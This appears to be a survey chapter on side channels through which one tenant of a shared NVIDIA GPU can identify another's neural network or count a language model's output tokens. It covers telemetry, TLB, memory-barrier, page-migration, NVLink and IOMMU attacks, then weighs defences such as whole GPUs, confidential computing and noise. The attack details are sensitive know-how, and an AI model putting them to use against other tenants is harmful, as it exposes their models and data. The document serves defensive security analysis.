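Blocking the NVML figure stops the attack as published, but a tenant can still time its own copies. Miao and colleagues used timing only for a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs pass messages across a boundary that should keep them apart. The channel carried 6.8 kilobits per second with 3.3% of the bits wrong. They did not use timing to identify models, although Gu and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that timed PCIe congestion. Such an attack is harder when the model moves little data, and other devices on the link add noise.

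As a fix, Miao and colleagues suggest giving each partition a fixed share of the link. With seven equal shares, a busy tenant would never get more than a seventh of the bandwidth, even if the other six were idle. They also suggest shaping the traffic dynamically, which might waste less bandwidth, but they tested neither idea. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receiving them.

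### Media engines under MPS

The same team found a leak in the GPU's media engines, which compress and decompress video and images. One engine decodes JPEG files, which is useful for training image models. NVML lets ordinary users see how busy this decoder is.

On an A100, the engine was busiest when AlexNet was training and less busy with larger networks, up to ResNet-50. A larger network spends longer on each batch of images, so it needs new batches less often. The readings also rose whenever the victim paused training to evaluate its model, because evaluation involves less computation per image. An attacker could use these peaks to measure the length of each pass through the training data, without running anything on the GPU.

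The evidence is thin, since the researchers showed example traces for only four networks and reported no accuracy figures. They also demonstrated the leak only under MPS. MIG gives each partition separate media engines, which should stop tenants from competing for them. The administrator still has to check that a tenant's NVML readings cover only that tenant's engines.

A provider that has to use MPS can block the NVML readings, but contention would remain. In tests, two video-encoding jobs sharing the encoder each took twice as long, so a tenant could probably detect a neighbour's jobs by timing its own. Giving every tenant a fixed share of each engine would reduce the contention but would again leave capacity idle.

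### The shared cache of address translations

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones. It keeps recent translations in several levels of small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). A translation that is missing from all of them takes noticeably longer to look up. MIG divides the cache that holds data, but on the A100 every partition shares the last-level TLB.

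*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) treats this as a performance problem. Each entry in the shared TLB can hold translations for 16 neighbouring 64-kilobyte pages, or 1 megabyte. When one tenant's translations push out another's, the second tenant's program slows down. Entries are often evicted before that program has used all 16 places.

An attacker can use the same effect to observe a neighbour. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) worked out how NVIDIA's TLBs are organised. By creating conflicts in a TLB shared between MIG partitions, an attacker could identify which convolutional network, a common type of image model, another partition was using. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack works only while the victim's model is loading.

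This restriction makes sense because loading a model accesses a lot of memory for the first time. Once a small network is running, the partition's own lower-level TLBs probably hold most of the translations it needs. A service that keeps its model loaded is therefore much less exposed, as on the Jetson boards. On an A100, a provider could also load a sensitive model before admitting other tenants, but this complicates scheduling, and the provider has to repeat it after every restart.

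NVIDIA says it has mitigated the TLB side channel on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Older GPUs seem to have no setting that divides the last-level TLB. Virtual machines are not a dependable substitute, since Jin, Guo and Zhang's 2026 attacks between virtual machines also used shared TLBs. A drawback of dividing the TLB in hardware is that a busy partition can no longer use entries that an idle one doesn't need.

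### Memory barriers on the H100

Gu and colleagues found a different leak on Hopper, in the second-level cache that MIG is supposed to separate. It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. A barrier in one partition slightly affects the cache in every other partition. Few machine-learning programs issue barriers directly, but launching a kernel on Hopper triggers them automatically.

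The researchers first noticed this in the performance counters. When they profiled a simple loop that hardly used memory, the counters recorded about 2,000 requests to the second-level cache. The count rose to about 43,000 when a program in another partition launched kernels continually, although the counters were supposed to cover only the loop. Administrators should therefore block tenants' access to the counters under MIG as well.

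An attacker who can't read the counters can still measure time. Barriers slow down a type of memory read that appears to enforce stricter ordering than an ordinary read. These reads took 0.7% longer on average while a neighbour was launching kernels, about 11 clock cycles on top of roughly 1,570. Ordinary reads slowed by a similar amount, but their times varied too much for individual measurements to be reliable. The attacker also has to run thousands of reads in parallel, because the delay hardly appears with fewer.

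#### Identifying models and counting tokens

A language model launches kernels so often that even this small delay gives a detailed trace. GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model, launched about 19,000 kernels in one run. The researchers recorded 20 language models 300 times each, for 3 seconds at a time, while varying the prompts. A classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28%. Because the attack tracks kernel launches, it works while the model is answering and does not require a recording of the model loading.

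The attacker could also count the tokens in GPT-Neo's answers. The model wrote 31 tokens in about 1.8 seconds, or nearly 60 milliseconds per token, and the attacker could take a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker found the exact number 97.4% of the time. Prompt length is harder to infer for some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, which processes the prompt so quickly that the attacker has very little to measure.

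These token counts depend on the model handling one request at a time. If it processes several together, the attacker can see when each answer ends but cannot reliably tell which prompt it belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that customers with a small partition often handle requests one at a time. That seems reasonable for personal use, but a busy service would normally combine requests for efficiency, which would also give it some privacy.

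#### How much noise the attack tolerates

Other tenants also launch kernels, and the attacker can't tell whose barrier caused a delay. To measure the effect of this noise, the researchers built a covert channel and calculated its capacity,

*C* = *R* × (1 − *H*(*e*)), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

*R* is the number of bits sent each second, *e* is the share of those bits that arrive wrong, and *H* is the fraction of the information lost to errors. *H* is 0 when there are no errors and 1 when half the bits are wrong, in which case the channel carries no information.

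The barrier channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kilobits a second on a quiet GPU and fell to 0.77 when two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second. By the same formula, the fastest PCIe channel that Miao and colleagues built had a capacity of about 5.4 kilobits a second. Capacity measures how fast two cooperating programs can communicate, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could identify a model on a busy GPU. But the measurements suggest that ordinary programs sharing the GPU will weaken the barrier signal without removing it.

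#### Different results on different generations

The attack worked on the H200 as well as the H100, and driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025 made no difference. It failed on the older A100 and A30, where barriers still cross between partitions but launching a kernel doesn't trigger them. The A100 may be safer than the H100 for a service that runs continuously, because the A100's TLB leaks while a model loads, whereas the H100's cache leaks while the model runs.

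NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of a fix for Hopper. It said Blackwell, the next generation, has stronger isolation between partitions, which weakens the signal. The researchers did not test AMD's similar partitioning feature on the MI300X, but they told AMD about the attack. AMD said it planned to advise customers to keep following established practices against side channels.

Model owners can defend themselves by merging many short kernels into a few long ones, which leaves the attacker fewer launches to detect. This takes a lot of engineering, especially if the software depends on closed libraries built from short kernels. Owners can also rent a second partition and issue random barriers from it. This means paying for hardware that does no useful work, but issuing the barriers from the model's own partition would slow the model considerably.

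### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 joins an Arm-based CPU and a Hopper GPU so closely that the GPU can read main memory directly. To speed up this access, hardware counters record how often the GPU uses each region of that memory. After 256 accesses, the counter notifies the driver, which moves the 64-kilobyte page in use into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG partitions share both the counters and the driver.

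The attacker observes only whether and when its own pages move. Unlike with performance counters, it never reads the values of these access counters, so blocking access to reported values cannot stop the attack.

#### Two signals from one mechanism

The GH200 has 256 access counters, each covering a 2-megabyte region, so it can track only 512 megabytes at once. When the counters run out, a new region takes over an old region's counter and erases its count. If an attacker's page doesn't move when expected, the attacker can infer that someone else's work has taken the page's counter. This method distinguished ten benchmark programs with about 94.5% accuracy, but the researchers had modified those programs to allocate their data in main memory. A model that stays in GPU memory would give the attacker much less to observe.

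The second signal comes from the driver, which handles requests to move pages one stage at a time. If a neighbour is starting a program or allocating memory, the attacker's page move is delayed. The attacker measures the delay by counting how many more times it can read the page before the page moves. The count is usually 20 to 30 on an idle machine.

The researchers used these delays to identify several kinds of workload:

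| What the victim ran | Number of candidates | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPU sample programs | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language models | 20 | 93.7% |
| CPU benchmarks, with no GPU work | 25 | 89.0% |

In these tests, the attacker trained and tested its classifier on the same machine. When the researchers trained it on a GH200 from one cloud service and tested it on another service's GH200 with a different driver version, accuracy on the 20 language models fell to 72%. Guessing would give 5%, so the traces share some features across machines, but an attacker who can't record traces on the victim's machine would be less accurate than the headline figure suggests.

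The version of the attack that worked across providers mainly measured the burst of activity when a model loads, so it would probably work less well against a server that had already been running for some time.

#### Estimating the number of tokens

The token count estimate, which has an average error of 4.6 tokens, also depends on when the program starts and stops. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, processed one of 20 prompts, and its program then shut down. The attacker looked for the disturbance the shutdown caused in the driver and converted its timing into a number of tokens. A line fitted to the timing and token counts explained 92% of the variation.

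A normal service keeps its model loaded between requests, so an attacker would have no shutdown to detect after each answer. The test recordings also seem to have come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the barrier attack's token counts, even though both assume the model handles one request at a time.

#### The vendor's view and possible fixes

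NVIDIA does not regard these findings as a security issue, so GH200 operators may not get a patch. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose dividing the access counters among the partitions and isolating each partition's use of the driver. Dividing the counters requires new hardware. Virtual machines with their own drivers would seem to isolate driver use, but NVIDIA does not support virtual GPUs on Arm machines such as the GH200. Even if it did, the delays might reappear in the software that manages the virtual GPUs.

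An operator could also try turning off counter-driven page migration. This should stop the attacker from triggering the moves, but it would slow down programs that use a lot of main memory. The researchers did not test this.

Detecting the attacker is also difficult. Some proposed defences rely on detecting contention through the GPU's performance counters, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect these to miss an attacker in another partition, because MIG also separates the counters. They suggest monitoring all partitions from the host. Until someone builds and tests such a monitor, the safest arrangement for a sensitive workload is one tenant per GH200.

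### Writes that reach the CPU's cache

*GhostAccess* (2026) uses a cache outside the GPU. Unified memory lets CPU and GPU programs use the same addresses for the same data, and some writes to this memory reach the CPU's last-level cache. Fu and colleagues report in their study of recurrent state that the attack used such writes to identify machine-learning workloads, including language models, across tenants with over 99% accuracy.

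MIG divides only the GPU, so it cannot separate tenants in a CPU cache. Many server processors let an operator reserve parts of the last-level cache for particular programs. These reservations may not apply to data arriving from a GPU, so the operator would have to test them before relying on them. Placing sensitive tenants on separate servers avoids the problem because they then share no CPU cache.

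### Choosing a remedy

Closing access to NVML and the performance counters is a sensible first step because it costs little compared with buying hardware. It also blocks device-wide readings that MIG leaves exposed, such as board power. The next step is to give each model enough GPU memory to avoid offloading, then to choose a GPU generation based on whether models load often or run continuously.

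| Component and how the attacker observes it | Evidence | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media engines, read through NVML | A100 under MPS: different traces for four image networks | Use MIG, or block NVML | A server-grade GPU, or the loss of standard monitoring tools |
| PCIe traffic, read through NVML | A100: 12 offloaded language models, 93.75% accuracy | Block NVML and avoid offloading | Loss of monitoring tools, larger partitions |
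| PCIe traffic, timed | A100: covert channel of 6.8 kilobits a second | Avoid offloading; fixed bandwidth shares are only a proposal | Larger partitions; unused bandwidth |
| Last-level TLB, timed | A100 generation: image models identified while loading | Hopper or later, according to NVIDIA; otherwise load models before admitting neighbours | New hardware, or harder scheduling |
| Memory barriers, timed | H100: 20 language models, F1 score 94.28%; exact answer length 97.4% of the time | Blackwell weakens the signal, according to NVIDIA; combine requests or merge kernels | New hardware, or engineering work |
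| Access counters and driver, timed | GH200: 20 language models, F1 score 93.7%; average error of 4.6 tokens | One tenant on each GH200 | No saving from sharing |
| CPU's last-level cache | Machine-learning workloads, over 99% accuracy | Separate servers; a divided CPU cache needs testing first | More servers, or less cache for each tenant |

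## Giving a tenant whole GPUs, whole servers or encrypted computing

Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids leaks between partitions, and a provider can go further by giving each tenant a whole server. Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant from the provider, which neither of these arrangements does.

### Whole GPUs

A tenant with a whole GPU does not share the GPU's time or internal caches with other tenants. Time-slicing probes, the attack on the shared TLB and the memory-barrier attack therefore stop working. The GPU's power draw and free memory reflect only that tenant's work.

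Other tenants may still be able to read those figures, or use the GPU, because the driver lets every account open its device files by default. The provider therefore has to enforce the allocation by assigning the GPU to a virtual machine or by giving each container only the device file for its own GPU. Setting the environment variable `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` is not enough, because the tenant can change it.

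#### Reaching another GPU's cache

Manufacturers build multi-GPU servers so that several GPUs can work on one large model, and NVLink lets a program on one GPU use memory on another. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) found in *Spy in the GPU-box* that this data is cached on the GPU whose memory holds it, not the GPU running the program. An attacker can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU and compete for its second-level cache without running anything there.

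The researchers used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. Each GPU has a 4-megabyte second-level cache, divided into 2,048 sets of 16 lines, with 128 bytes per line. The attacker used Prime+Probe, filling a set with 16 lines of the attacker's own data. In one test, reads took about 630 clock cycles when the data was still in the cache and about 950 when another program had pushed it out.

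By watching 256 sets in this way, the attacker could tell with 99.91% accuracy which of six NVIDIA sample programs was running. The result for neural networks is much more preliminary. When the victim trained a small network with one hidden layer, the average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons to 10,197 with 512. The researchers compared four sizes on a quiet machine and gave no accuracy figure for telling them apart.

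They argued that MIG would not help, because it did not support multi-GPU work at the time and could not separate requests arriving over NVLink. They could not test this because their GPUs predate MIG. They also considered it impractical to block programs' access to memory on other GPUs, since most large multi-GPU workloads depend on that access. But a provider only needs to block it between tenants. If the attacker's virtual machine or container cannot open the victim's GPU, the attacker cannot reserve memory there, and each tenant's own GPUs can still work together.

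#### Timing and counting traffic on NVLink

The NVLink connection also leaks information about a victim's transfers. In *NVBleed*, the attacker repeatedly copied 256 bytes, the most that fits in one packet, and timed each copy. A victim's transfer of only 4 bytes could delay the copy by more than 10%.

If the counters are open, the attacker can also read the amount of traffic. NVIDIA provides two versions of most NVLink counters. The "user" version covers the reader's own transfers, while the "total" version covers everybody's traffic on the link, including the victim's.

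The researchers recorded 18 programs 50 times each. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training, including AlexNet, VGG16 and two ResNets. The victim spread its work over two, four or eight GPUs, and the attacker monitored one of the links. The table gives the highest F1 score that any of the three classifiers achieved. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

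| Machine | GPUs used by the victim | Timing alone | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, V100 GPUs | 2 | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| Google Cloud, V100 GPUs | 4 | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| Google Cloud, V100 GPUs | 8 | 73.41% | 85.40% |
| DGX-1, P100 GPUs | 2 | 82.69% | 92.22% |
| DGX-1, P100 GPUs | 4 | 88.04% | 95.43% |
| DGX-1, P100 GPUs | 8 | 82.27% | 90.91% |

The study's main result, 97.8%, relied on open counters, but timing alone scored nearly as high on the same machine. Closing the counters lowered the score by at most 12 percentage points. Closing them while tenants still share NVLink therefore solves only a small part of the problem.

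The attacker had already recorded all 18 programs and could detect activity only when the victim's GPUs exchanged data. The V100 dates from 2017. The researchers left later versions of NVLink and NVSwitch, the switch chip that connects the GPUs in newer servers, to future work.

*NVBleed* also includes an attack between virtual machines. The researchers rented a machine from Google with four V100 GPUs, created two virtual machines inside it and gave each two GPUs. The victim used the 3D program Blender, which sent data between GPUs 0 and 1. The attacker read the counters on GPU 2, which had a link to GPU 1 that neither tenant was using. The readings still followed the victim's traffic closely enough for the attacker to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.57%.

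This attack needs the counters because the timing attack fails from a separate virtual machine. It shows that an idle link can carry information between tenants. However, it did not identify any neural networks, and both virtual machines belonged to the researchers, so it is not evidence that Google places two customers' GPUs in this arrangement. A provider can avoid the problem by giving each group of directly linked GPUs to a single tenant. The command `nvidia-smi topo -m` shows which GPUs are directly linked.

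#### Meeting in main memory

GPUs without NVLink still exchange data with the same main memory. Song and colleagues used this path in a timing attack that estimated the length of a language model's answers. The attack's success depends on how many different pages of memory the victim writes to.

When a GPU accesses main memory, a component called the IOMMU translates the addresses and checks that the GPU may use them. It keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the victim writes to many pages, this cache runs out of room, and the IOMMU looks up translations in main memory. These lookups appear to compete with the attacker's reads. When the victim wrote 4 gigabytes a second, the attacker's reads slowed by 80 nanoseconds if the writes covered a large region and hardly at all if they stayed within a small one.

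Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal, but this is not an acceptable fix because the IOMMU also keeps one tenant's GPU out of another tenant's memory. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers works better. In a server with two processors, each processor usually has its own controllers. When victim and attacker used the same controller, the attacker's reads slowed by 336 nanoseconds from a baseline of 845. When they used different controllers, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds. A provider can therefore give each tenant the GPUs and memory attached to one processor, although a two-processor server then has room for only two such tenants.

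Some services may not need this protection. The researchers detected nothing from vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, when it ran with a cache extension that moves data in short bursts. With other software that wrote to main memory steadily, the attack worked if requests were at least a couple of seconds apart. It was less accurate when the model's own output determined where it stopped, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 between estimated and true length, compared with 0.99 when the researchers fixed the lengths.

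PCIe is another path between tenants. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPUs in different virtual machines passed messages over it. A provider can deal with these paths one at a time, but researchers keep finding new ones, so a tenant with a very valuable secret may prefer a server with no other tenants.

### Whole servers

When a tenant has the whole machine, no other tenant can time the caches, memory or links from inside it. Totals for the whole machine also become harmless, so the provider does not have to hide them, and developers can keep their profilers and monitoring tools.

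Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out servers reserved for one customer, under names such as "Dedicated Host" and "sole-tenant node", though not with every type of GPU. A virtual machine that has all eight of a server's GPUs often has the server to itself. The customer should ask the provider to confirm this, because software inside a virtual machine cannot reliably detect whether other virtual machines share the server. An organisation that runs its own cluster can reserve groups of servers for each tenant, but the scheduler has to enforce the reservation.

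Tenants on separate servers can still share hardware. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, NVLink connects 72 GPUs across 18 servers. The tests in *NVBleed* do not cover these racks, so they do not show whether the racks leak in the same way. But a provider that promises a tenant exclusive hardware should also keep other tenants out of that tenant's part of the NVLink network.

#### What remains without neighbours

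Malicious software can still reach the machine through the tenant's own account, for example in a compromised package or monitoring tool. If it runs with the same rights as the model, it may be able to copy the weights without a side channel. If it runs under another account or in another container, it is in the same position as an unprivileged neighbour. The tenant should then apply the restrictions on counters, memory totals and telemetry, which it can easily do as the server's administrator.

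The operator can also still observe the workload, since it controls the hypervisor or at least the management hardware. A whole server gives it a cleaner signal than a shared one because every server-wide total describes a single customer.

#### The cost of idle hardware

If a server has *N* GPUs and the tenant needs *k* of them, the tenant pays

*N* ÷ *k*

times as much for each GPU it uses. A tenant that needs two GPUs out of eight pays four times as much, and six GPUs stand idle. The difference is much greater for a small model. Eight GPUs divided into seven partitions each could serve 56 tenants, so a customer who needs one partition would be paying for 56.

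The real cost is often lower because the tenant can fill the idle GPUs with its own training or testing. A provider can also let tenants take turns using a whole server, which suits training jobs that last a few hours but not a service that must respond at any time. Exclusive use may cost nothing extra for a large company running a model on all eight GPUs.

### Confidential computing

In confidential computing on a GPU, the tenant's virtual machine runs under a CPU feature, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, that encrypts its memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. The provider then assigns one or more whole GPUs to the virtual machine.

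*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the protection extends to the GPU. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU set up a shared secret key, and the GPU then supplies evidence of its identity, firmware and settings. Checking this evidence is called attestation. CUDA programs can run only after the check succeeds, and a careful tenant waits until then to send its model and data.

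To move data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and places it in a "bounce buffer", a part of main memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it in a protected part of its own memory.

| Component | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic on NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
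| The GPU's own memory | Not encrypted, but closed to outside access | Encrypted, according to outside researchers |
| Performance counters | Disabled | Disabled |

The outside account of Blackwell's memory comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). NVIDIA's white paper mentions only NVLink as newly encrypted. On Hopper, a firewall stops other GPUs from reaching the protected memory over NVLink, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides. The firewall should stop the attack in *Spy in the GPU-box*, since the attacker could no longer place data in the victim's cache. To use several Hopper GPUs confidentially with NVLink, a tenant has to take all eight in the server.

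#### Counters and telemetry

NVIDIA disables all the GPU's performance counters in the normal confidential mode to prevent side-channel attacks. A developer mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption but re-enables the counters. The attestation report shows when this mode is on, so a tenant should not send a model to a GPU whose report shows it.

The other change limits the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians monitor the hardware even when the main system is down. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the controller's access to tenants' data and gives it only general information about the card's health. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether this information includes power or temperature. NVIDIA separately advises disabling telemetry for confidential workloads, which suggests that the mode may not disable all telemetry by itself.

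#### What the operator can still measure

The operator owns the building and the power supply, so it can measure how much electricity the server uses regardless of what the GPU reports. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to give off stronger physical signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data. Encryption does not hide these signals. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode leaves energy use unchanged, which gives no reason to expect a different power trace.

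The host cannot read the encrypted transfers, but it can also see when they happen and how large they are. If a language model sends each token back to the CPU as it is produced, the host could infer the length of the answer, and it would learn more from an offloaded model.

Confidential computing may protect against some neighbours by accident. Song and colleagues found no usable signal from transfers that passed through an intermediate buffer. NVIDIA's confidential mode uses bounce buffers that work in a similar way, but the researchers did not test it. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt data directly on the link if the processor supports it, which removes the bounce buffer and perhaps this protection.

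#### What the vendor promises

NVIDIA's white paper lists software attacks and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the confidential mode covers, and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". It does not list side channels as either covered or excluded. Its section on side channels discusses the management controller, and another section explains why the counters are disabled. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) adopts NVIDIA's threat model and interprets it as excluding all side channels.

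These accounts are compatible if NVIDIA closes particular side channels that it knows about but doesn't promise to prevent others, and customers should read the offer that way. The offer is difficult to check independently because most of the relevant software is closed-source, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side-channel leakage while language models generate text among the open problems in confidential computing.

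#### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU itself. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), matrix multiplication on a B300 ran within about 0.2% of its normal speed. Nearly all the slowdown comes from the path between the virtual machine and the GPU. Software for language models normally copies data while the GPU is computing, but confidential mode makes these operations wait for one another.

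Some of the delay is fixed for each operation, so it matters less when the GPU does more work between operations. If confidential mode adds one millisecond to each step, a 5-millisecond step takes 20% longer and a 50-millisecond step takes 2% longer. Busy services that process many requests together therefore slow down least. The second source of delay, encrypting traffic on NVLink, grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange.

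These two costs explain why published figures differ so widely. Tinfoil (2026), which offers confidential computing commercially, measured both inference and training on Blackwell.

| Source | Workload on Blackwell | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, standard software | 30–40% |
| Tinfoil | Time between tokens, adapted software | About 1% |
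| Tinfoil | Time between tokens, unadapted software, GPU fully occupied | About 30% |
| Tinfoil | Time between tokens, few requests at once | Over 100% |
| Tinfoil | Training | 18–32% |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both sources have a commercial interest in the technology, which makes their agreement on a loss of about 30% with unadapted software more convincing. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for a large Qwen model on the B300 once the model is answering requests steadily. A buyer should ask for a test on its own model with a realistic number of users, because a personal assistant that serves one person at a time could have a relatively high overhead.

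Microsoft and Google have rented out confidential H100s since at least 2025. Google's come with Intel TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The same study cites earlier work in which switching between models took longer in confidential mode, so this mode better suits a service that keeps one model loaded.

### Matching the choice to the attacker

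| Where the attacker sits | Suitable choice | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Another account or container on the machine | A separate virtual machine with whole GPUs, or a whole server for a valuable model | Timing of main memory and PCIe, unless the tenant has the server |
| A virtual machine on the same GPU | A whole GPU | Timing of main memory and PCIe |
| A virtual machine on the same server, with its own GPU | No direct NVLink connection and a separate memory controller, or a whole server | Little is known about other shared parts |
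| The machine's operator | Confidential computing | Power use, and the timing and size of transfers |
| Malicious software in the tenant's own account | None of these; use separate accounts and restrict readings | Anything that the account itself can read |

A tenant that distrusts both its neighbours and the operator should combine confidential computing with a whole server. On Hopper, the confidential mode for eight GPUs already requires a whole server, so the tenant pays extra only for the GPUs it cannot fill. This combination may not hide which model is running, because the operator could try to identify it from power measurements without decrypting anything. A tenant that needs to keep that secret would have to run the model on hardware it controls.

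## Adding noise or reporting less often

Administrators can't always block a reading, because other software may depend on it. Schedulers check free memory before they place a job on a GPU. Providers may charge by energy or by hours of use, and they monitor temperatures to detect failing fans. Users rely on the readings too. If a GPU is busy only 40% of the time during training, the program is probably waiting for data, and its owner may be able to speed it up. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites earlier work that used hardware readings to plan a data centre's energy supply and to estimate how reliable GPUs are.

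Rahman and Tajdari also propose that regulators use NVML readings, taken once a second, to verify what data centres run. Their classifier used nine such readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and taking the readings did not measurably slow the GPU.

Many of these uses belong to the operator, whose software can run with administrator rights and keep the exact figures. A provider can therefore give tenants less informative figures without harming its own scheduling or billing. It can show each tenant only that tenant's share, round the figures, update them less often or add random noise. The workload can instead be changed so that exact readings of its power or memory use reveal little.

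### Showing each tenant only its own share

A figure that covers only a user's own programs reveals nothing about other users' programs and is usually more useful to that user than a total across all users. LXCFS already provides such figures for main memory in containers.

Each tenant's share has to be strictly reserved, though. Suppose a provider tells two tenants that each has 40 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, but lets either use more while the other is idle. A tenant can keep allocating memory until the driver refuses, and the amount it got reveals how much its neighbour is using. Strict quotas prevent this but leave some memory idle.

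A provider can only estimate each tenant's share of a power or temperature reading. If tenants need to see these readings, the provider has to make the total less precise.

### Rounding and slower updates

Rounding works best for a quantity that stays steady. If the system reports memory to the nearest 500 megabytes, a model that uses 40 megabytes more as it writes an answer usually leaves the figure unchanged, but two models whose weights differ by several gigabytes are still easy to tell apart. The 40-megabyte increase can still show if the total is near the point where the rounded figure changes. An attacker can move the total to that point by reserving a little memory, because the attacker's own use counts towards it.

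Power fluctuates constantly, so rounding the readings hides much less than it would if the draw were steady. Suppose a GPU draws 200.3 watts on average and varies by about a watt. If the driver reports whole watts, the attacker gets readings such as 199, 200, 201 and 202, and their average is still very close to 200.3.

Slower updates hide short events. If the driver refreshes a figure once a second, an attacker who queries it more often only gets repeats. A language model that writes a token every 60 milliseconds produces about 17 tokens between updates, so the attacker can't count them individually. But a model that runs for hours still produces thousands of readings, and even a few slow readings can be enough for an easy task. Rahman and Tajdari needed only five seconds of data to distinguish training from other work with about 98% accuracy, though identifying one model among twenty is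 much harder.

Slower updates give even less protection when a reading is a running total. On recent GPUs, NVML reports the energy used since the driver loaded. An attacker can take just two readings an hour apart and divide the difference by 3,600 seconds to get the average power for that hour.

Both measures protect only the figures that a vendor changes, as the 2023 study of iOS showed.

### How averaging removes noise

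In 2011, Linux developers discussed how to protect the files that show how much data each program reads and writes. One of them objected that randomly changing the figures would harm legitimate programs, whose statistics would go up and down for no reason. The security specialist known as Solar Designer (2011) replied that noise would not help much anyway, even if it was much larger than the signal, because an attacker would just need more samples.

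As in the Jetson calculation, averaging *n* independent readings divides the noise by √*n*. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation *σ* and two models differ by *δ*, an attacker who wants them to stand *d* standard deviations apart therefore needs

*n* = (*d* × *σ* ÷ *δ*)² readings.

If two models' average power draw differs by 2 watts and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 watts, an attacker needs (3 × 20 ÷ 2)² = 900 readings to separate them by three standard deviations. An attacker who then picks the model whose known average is closer to the average of the readings is right about 93% of the time. Collecting 900 readings takes about 129 seconds at 7 readings a second, the rate in *Energon*. It takes 15 minutes at one reading a second and 15 hours at one a minute.

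Rounding adds very little to this protection. If the 20 watts are real fluctuations in the GPU's power, rounding each reading to the nearest 10 watts raises the number of readings needed from 900 to only about 919.

Doubling the noise quadruples the time the attacker needs. But to make the attacker wait a whole day at one reading a second, the noise would have to be about 196 watts. On a card that draws at most 300 watts, a single reading would then be almost useless to an honest user. Users who only want the average power of a long job can average the readings, as the attacker does, so noise mostly harms users who need a quick answer, such as whether a change to their code has made any difference.

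If a provider adds noise, it should do so once per update and give every reader the same result. If each query received fresh noise, an attacker could collect 900 readings in a fraction of a second, and slower updates would no longer help.

### When averaging fails

An attacker may not have time to collect enough readings. If the workload in the example runs for only a minute, the attacker gets 420 readings at 7 a second and picks the right model about 85% of the time. At one reading a second, this falls to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. But if the same workload runs every hour, the attacker can combine readings from several runs.

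Averaging is also slower if the noise lasts from one reading to the next. If each reading's noise has a correlation *ρ* with that of the reading before, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, *n* readings are worth only about

*n* × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.9, this is a nineteenth of *n*, so the attacker in the example needs 17,100 readings, or about 41 minutes at 7 a second.

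In the extreme case, the provider chooses one random offset when a workload starts and adds it to every reading. Averaging can't remove this offset, so the offset hides the workload's average power. It doesn't hide changes, such as the steps as a model loads, because the attacker can cancel it by subtracting each reading from the next. Fast noise hides sudden changes but not the long-term average, so a defence against both averaging and subtraction needs some noise that changes quickly and some that lasts.

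Other tenants' work can provide both kinds, but it is no more dependable as a defence here than it was on the Jetson board.

### Noise with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy offers a way to choose the amount of noise. Computer scientists developed it so that organisations could publish facts about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A procedure *A* that adds noise is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two databases *x* and *x*′ that differ in one entry and any set *Z* of possible outputs,

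P(*A*(*x*) is in *Z*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*A*(*x*′) is in *Z*).

If *ε* is small, every output is almost as likely with one database as with the other. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise must be larger if one entry can change the result more, or if *ε* is smaller.

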